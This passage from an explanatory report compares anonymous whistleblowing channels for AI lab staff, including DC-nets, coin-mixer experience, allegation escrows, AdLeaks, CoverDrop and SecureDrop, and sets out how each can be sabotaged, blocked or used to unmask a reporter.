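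If the servers require a minimum attendance to protect anonymity, people can again sabotage a round by staying offline. In a group of 40 with a minimum of 30, a round can't go ahead if 11 people are absent. Those people haven't sent any false data, so there is nothing to trace.

### Failures in working systems

There is little experience with DC-nets outside the laboratory. Shirali and colleagues note that people rarely used them in practice until newer designs made them more efficient. Dissent was a research prototype when Feigenbaum and Ford described it, and Flashbots' *Network Anonymized Mempools* describes plans for a channel called Flashnet but includes no operating record.

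The cryptocurrency Decred has the longest record. Decred's *Iterating Privacy* (2019) introduced a feature that lets users mix their coins so that nobody can link a coin's new address to its previous owner. It uses a version of DiceMix, the protocol that opens everyone's keys after a failed run. According to Decred's *CoinShuffle++*, the system starts a mix every 15 minutes. Each mix takes at most four exchanges of messages plus two for every malicious participant, so the delay grows linearly with the number of saboteurs, as in the simple model. The groups are much smaller than a lab's staff, with 4 to 64 participants according to the software documentation, pkg.go.dev's *mixing* (2026).

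There seem to be no published figures for how often these mixes fail, but they evidently fail often enough to need a penalty. In November 2025 Decred began barring coins for 24 hours if they had failed to complete too many mixes, which it said would help in cases of misbehavior, "intentional or otherwise". The wallet's release notes, Decred's *Releases*, describe the same penalty for participants who time out and for those whom the group catches sending bad data, so Decred has in effect given up trying to separate absence from sabotage.

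Decred's own software caused some of the failures. In December 2025, Decred fixed a bug that had stopped wallets from mixing after they lost their network connection. A later release, *dcrd v2.1.5*, corrected a rule that had penalized participants who were left out of a mix only because the mix had grown too big.

A lab could copy these penalties but not Decred's method of finding culprits, because revealing the keys would expose the reporter. Even for coins, Decred's developers say the method is safe only if everyone is mixing the same amount.

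Two Bitcoin mixers, Wasabi and Whirlpool, use a central coordinator instead of a DC-net, but they also need every participant to complete the round. *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* (Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues, 2026) attributes most dropouts to network problems. Whirlpool and the first version of Wasabi abandon the round when someone drops out, while the current version of Wasabi tries again with the remaining participants. All of them temporarily ban the coins of participants who dropped out.

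Svenda and colleagues took part in 601 Wasabi mixes using unmodified wallets. They stopped any session that lasted more than 24 hours. These delays happened mainly because the coordinator had banned some of their coins, even though they had followed the rules. They explain that failure rates are hard to find because the public blockchain records only successful mixes, and only the coordinator knows who failed to sign.

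An attack on the network can also make honest people look like saboteurs. Wasabi Wallet's *Tor Optimization for Better Coinjoins* describes an attack on Tor that made mixes infrequent. The coordinator blocks coins that repeatedly fail to sign, so people with broken connections risked having their coins blocked until the developers changed how wallets connected.

These systems serve strangers who can come back in 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a few hundred colleagues would keep an app running. They do suggest that most failures at a lab would come from bad connections and faulty software.

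### Who may expel a colleague?

Cryptocurrency mixers can ban a disruptor's coins, but a lab group would have to exclude a colleague. If managers decided whom to exclude, they could protect an ally or remove someone they suspected of reporting. If members voted instead, 21 colluders in a group of 40 could expel the honest members one by one, and even an honest majority might hesitate to expel its boss.

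The software could instead exclude people automatically when it has proof that their devices sent false data. That would be quick and would treat senior staff like everyone else. But a bug, a damaged file or an employer's monitoring software could make a device send false data when its owner has done nothing wrong, and a faulty update could make hundreds of members look like saboteurs at once. The software should therefore stop and ask the server operators to investigate if more than a few devices send false data at the same time. Saboteurs could trigger this by jamming together, but they would all expose themselves in a single round.

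Temporary bans are easier on people with faulty devices, but they give saboteurs more chances. Under a 24-hour ban, two saboteurs could take turns and block a daily channel forever. If each ban were twice as long as the last, starting at one round, five saboteurs could block the first 20 daily rounds in a row, compared with five rounds under permanent bans. A reasonable compromise is to let each person return once, with a new device. Five saboteurs could then delay a report by at most ten days, and an honest member whose laptop had failed could rejoin.

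Keeping exclusion from the channel separate from workplace discipline would also help. Someone who loses their place because of a broken laptop shouldn't have it recorded in their personnel file. Exclusion already deprives them of a way to report and leaves their colleagues with less anonymity.

Excluding people works only if they can't rejoin under another name. Decred's participants use new keys for every mix so that nobody can connect one mix with the next, and its developers accept that this makes it harder to track who misbehaves. They suggest that participants could also sign with a permanent key. A lab channel doesn't hide who its members are, so each person on the payroll can have one permanent key.

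Checking members against the payroll would keep out an expelled engineer who tried to rejoin under another name, but it would not stop the employer, which controls the payroll. A manager could add 100 contractors, some of whom might not exist. If each spoiled one daily round before being expelled, they could block the channel for 100 days. They would also make the anonymity set look larger than it was. Someone independent, such as a union, would have to check that new members were real people. The group could also limit new members to, for example, ten a month. Newcomers could then spoil at most ten of that month's rounds, but a fast-growing lab would have a long waiting list.

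The employer can also remove people from the list by dismissing them. An engineer dismissed after raising a concern internally would lose access to the channel just when they had most to report. Letting members keep their access for a few months after they leave the job would prevent this.

### When the employer is the saboteur

The delay formula doesn't apply to an employer, because the group can't expel it. Feigenbaum and Ford explain that anyone who runs a network can stop its users from reaching Tor, since the addresses of Tor's relays are public. China and Iran have done this on a national scale. Tor partly solves this with unlisted relays, which numbered about 2,000 when Feigenbaum and Ford wrote. A lab channel with five servers would be far easier to block, and an employer can also delete the app from every work laptop.

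Staff could avoid the office network by using separate devices on home connections, but the employer could still forbid them to use those devices. Many would comply, and attendance could fall below the minimum. The employer could also refuse to say who was on the payroll, leaving the list of members out of date.

An employer that ran any part of the channel might not have to admit that it was blocking reports. Peter Todd, who analyzed attacks on Wasabi, describes how a dishonest coordinator could turn away selected participants, who would see only what looked like a temporary failure. The operator of the most popular Wasabi coordinator paid for the analysis, so this finding is more credible because it goes against the operator's interests. An employer could likewise describe a shutdown as maintenance.

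The server operators could make this harder by publishing how many members took part in each round and whether it succeeded. A regulator could then see that the channel had gone down two days before a release and ask why. California law gives staff only limited help. If the lab had been using the channel to comply with SB 53, it would have to give them another way to report anonymously, but an ordinary hotline would probably be enough.

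## Which other systems avoid a single trusted recipient?

If an employer shuts down a DC-net, staff have alternatives to a hotline, where one person can discard a report unnoticed. They can split a report among several independent organizations, hide it in the traffic of a popular app or website, or send it to a newsroom over Tor. None of these requires hundreds of colleagues to keep a device online, and all of them hide the reporter's name better than a typical hotline does, at least at first. However, none shows the rest of the staff that a report has arrived.

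### Escrows that wait for a second witness

An allegation escrow keeps an accusation secret until other people make the same one. Legal scholars proposed it for cases such as sexual misconduct, where victims may be afraid to be the first to accuse someone powerful. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes Callisto, an escrow for students that was then running at 13 universities. Victims who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the escrow encourages reporting, since people who visit the site are probably already thinking about reporting.

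Callisto's operator is itself a trusted recipient, who could suppress an accusation or warn the accused. Arun and colleagues divide the operator's job among several organizations, which they also call escrows. At a lab, these might include a union and a regulator. The system works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** Each employee proves their identity and creates several one-time keys. The escrows jointly stamp each key, although each of them holds only a share of it. They also store the employee's name in a form that lets a majority of them match it to the key later.
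2. **Submission.** The employee connects over Tor and shows a stamped key, which proves that a registered person is writing but not who. The employee then submits the encrypted text, with shares of its decryption key and of a label stating who did what. They also set a threshold, the number of matching reports that must exist before the escrows may release theirs.
3. **Matching.** The escrows jointly scramble each label with a secret that none of them holds alone. Identical labels give identical results, so the escrows can find matches without reading the labels.
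4. **Release.** Once there are enough matching reports to satisfy everyone's threshold, the escrows combine their shares and send the texts and the authors' names to an agreed authority.

Suppose three matching reports have thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrows can't release any of them yet. If a fourth arrives with a threshold of 3, they release it along with the reports with thresholds of 2 and 3, and keep the one with a threshold of 5 sealed.

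With nine escrows, any five can unmask a reporter by colluding, but four can't. A single escrow can stall the process by refusing to cooperate, but the others can identify it and continue without it. The system can then withstand three colluders instead of four.

Arun and colleagues loaded a prototype with a million allegations and tested it with up to nine escrows, on servers from Virginia to Mumbai. Registering a key took tens of seconds, which is fast enough for something people do every few months. A saboteur can't do much harm by flooding the system, because the work needed for each new allegation doesn't grow with the number already filed, and each person can file only a limited number, such as ten a year.

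Fake accusations are more dangerous because anyone can file one to find out whether a real one exists. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by revealing the names behind both reports when they match. They also let escrows compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of matches. Otherwise, someone could search without being named by setting a threshold of 5,000. But these measures may not deter a manager's accomplice at a lab. If B has reported a skipped safety test with a threshold of two, the accomplice can file a matching report and trigger the release of B's name. The accomplice will look like a second honest witness, and the manager will find out about B if the authority isn't discreet.

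An escrow also works poorly for an incident that only one person saw. If only one employee had noticed the false tip in Philadelphia, their report would have stayed sealed. Lowering the threshold to one would have released it immediately, along with the employee's name.

More witnesses don't guarantee a match. Suppose six people know about the skipped test, and each of B's five colleagues independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that enough of them join B is 67% with a threshold of two and 26% with a threshold of three. The labels must also be identical, but one engineer might call the incident a skipped test and another might call it a false statement to the board. Escrows are better suited to repeated misconduct by one manager, if the people affected are willing to be named together.

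### Hiding reports in ordinary traffic

In a DC-net, colleagues with nothing to report provide cover for those who have something to report. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed getting this cover from people who read websites with advertisements. In its design, AdLeaks, code in each advertisement makes the reader's browser encrypt a zero and send it to the AdLeaks servers. A whistleblower installs a modified browser that sends an encrypted piece of a report instead. Someone who records all the traffic can't tell the encrypted zeros from the encrypted pieces of reports.

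AdLeaks uses a form of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Servers called aggregators can therefore combine many transmissions without decrypting them, and adding the zeros leaves a report unchanged. Pieces of reports collide if they are in the same total, as in a DC-net, so the modified browser sends more pieces than the recipients need to rebuild the file.

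Roth and colleagues assumed that each browser would send 50 transmissions a day, each carrying up to 2,303 bytes of data. At that rate, a 2-megabyte file takes about three weeks to send. But a 2,000-byte report fits into a single transmission, which gets through at least 90% of the time at the heaviest load they planned for. If a whistleblower sent the report three times, the chance that all three copies would fail is about one in a thousand.

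A few trusted machines hold the decryption keys, and their operators can read every report and ignore any they dislike. These machines receive only combined data, so their operators can't tell who sent a report unless they work with a dishonest aggregator.

An aggregator can also test a suspect without the keys by adding the suspect's transmissions to a tempting document and submitting the result. If AdLeaks never publishes the document, the suspect was probably sending something that garbled it. Ten such tests could find one whistleblower among 1,000 suspects, but each requires a real secret worth publishing.

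In designing AdLeaks, Roth and colleagues put hiding whistleblowers ahead of delivering their reports. They built only a prototype and left the problems of blocking and flooding for later research. An employer could block AdLeaks on the office network by filtering out its advertisements.

CoverDrop uses the same idea. In workshops with news organizations, its designers learned that sources had no secure way to make first contact with a reporter. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) warns that by the time sources move to a safer channel, it may already be too late. The Guardian added a revised version to its news app in 2025. When a reader closes the app, it waits for a random time, typically about ten minutes, and then sends two encrypted messages of fixed length. These are normally dummies, but a source's message replaces one of them. The app has about a million daily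 users, according to *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* (Tobitt, 2026).

*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers of encryption on each real message. A server in a building that The Guardian controls holds the key to the outer layer. It removes that layer, discards the dummy messages, shuffles the real ones and publishes them in batches of fixed size. Only the chosen journalist has the key to the inner layer. An intruder in The Guardian's rented cloud services therefore can't identify sources, but anyone with the outer key and a record of the incoming traffic can. Hugenroth and colleagues accept that sources have to trust the newspaper, and suggest that a later version could pass messages through servers run by several news organizations, which would bring it closer to an anytrust channel.

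Luke Hoyland, who leads The Guardian's investigations and reporting developer teams, told Tobitt that the tips are far better than those from any other platform and have led to front-page stories. The newspaper won't say which stories, because that could expose its sources, so outsiders can't check his claim. No other newsroom was thought to have adopted the system by March 2026.

Staff at an AI lab can already use it on their own phones, where a news app is much less suspicious than Tor. It carries only short texts, typically a little over 800 characters, and each message can take up to an hour. That is enough to tell a reporter which police website to ask about, but not to send logs. A lab that put the same system in a staff app would have only a few hundred people to provide cover.

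### Sending documents over Tor

Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, a submission website that sources can reach only over Tor. Tor wraps data in layers of encryption and normally passes it through three relays. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals where to send the data next. No single relay can connect the source to the newsroom, and the newsroom never receives the source's network address. The source gets a codename to log in again and read replies.

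Someone who broke into the newsroom's server could read new submissions but still couldn't find the sources' network addresses, according to The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017). Submissions are readable there because the server receives each one before encrypting it for the journalists. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement with end-to-end encryption, which would keep the text from whoever runs the server. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which maintains SecureDrop, planned to begin adding it in 2026.

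An employer can see who is using Tor on its own network. Someone who can watch both ends of a connection can learn more by comparing the timing and amount of traffic. To limit this risk, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users* advises sources never to visit SecureDrop sites at home or at work. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* says that an observer of the whole internet might link a source to a particular newsroom or journalist. The Tor Project excluded such observers from its original threat model, and *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost nobody has such a complete view in practice. But the broadcaster DW reported that German investigators had identified a Tor user by timing analysis, and quoted an expert who thought that only government agents could do this.

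Observers may be able to identify Tor users without detailed traffic data. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*, located hidden websites using the kind of rough traffic summaries that network operators routinely collect. They looked for the sites rather than their visitors, so the result is only indirect evidence of a risk to sources. An AI lab is unlikely to have such data for networks other than its own. A DC-net avoids this kind of traffic analysis because every member sends the same amount of data in each round.

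Tor also can't make a newsroom act on a report. SecureDrop's administrators can delete a submission without the source knowing. If they delete the source's account, the source can tell because the codename stops working. SecureDrop assumes that its host wants to protect sources and will accept documents whatever they contain. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper, but not for a lab that runs SecureDrop itself. A source who gets no answer can send the report to another newspaper, so no single editor can suppress it.

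A harder problem is showing that the source is an insider, because anyone can send forged documents to a SecureDrop site. Hugenroth and colleagues say it is unusual for a source to remain completely anonymous to the journalist, because the journalist may need to confirm that the source works for the company. The journalist then becomes a trusted recipient of the source's name.

### How each channel fails

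The table compares what people can do by attacking or misusing each channel. It leaves out clues in the report itself and monitoring software on the reporter's device.

| Channel | Who can unmask the reporter? | Who can block a report? | Is blocking visible? | Do readers know an insider wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hotline | The operator, if it keeps names or network addresses | The operator | Usually not | Not without checking who the reporter is |
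| Secure Allegation Escrows | A majority of escrows; the authority, after release | An escrow, until the others exclude it; the authority, after release | The other escrows notice a refusal, but the reporter can't tell whether a match exists | Yes, if only staff can register |
| AdLeaks | Dishonest aggregators, especially with the decryption keys | Network operators, aggregators or key holders | Usually not | No |
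| CoverDrop | The news organization | The news organization or someone who floods it | Usually not | Not until the source proves it |
| SecureDrop | Someone watching both ends of the Tor connection | The newsroom or a network operator | A blocked connection is, but a deleted report isn't | Not until the source proves it |
| DC-net without servers | Everyone who shares a key with the reporter, acting together | Any member, until the group traces them | Usually | Yes |
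| DC-net with anytrust servers | All the server operators together | Any one operator; in some designs, any member until traced | Usually | Yes |

Far more people can block a report in a DC-net than in a hotline, but it is much harder to do so unnoticed. If a hotline manager deletes B's report about the skipped test, B's colleagues have no reason to ask about it, and the manager can say in the monthly updates required by SB 53 that the investigation is continuing. If D jams the same report in a DC-net, B and the other members can usually see that something went wrong, so B can go to a newspaper while the group tries to find out who jammed it.

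B could also combine these systems by publishing a short report through the DC-net with a new public key in it, then sending the logs to a newspaper through SecureDrop, signed with the matching private key. If the journalist has a trustworthy record of the round and the list of members, the signature shows that the logs came from the person who wrote the report. The journalist would then know that the source was on the lab's staff without having to learn B's name.
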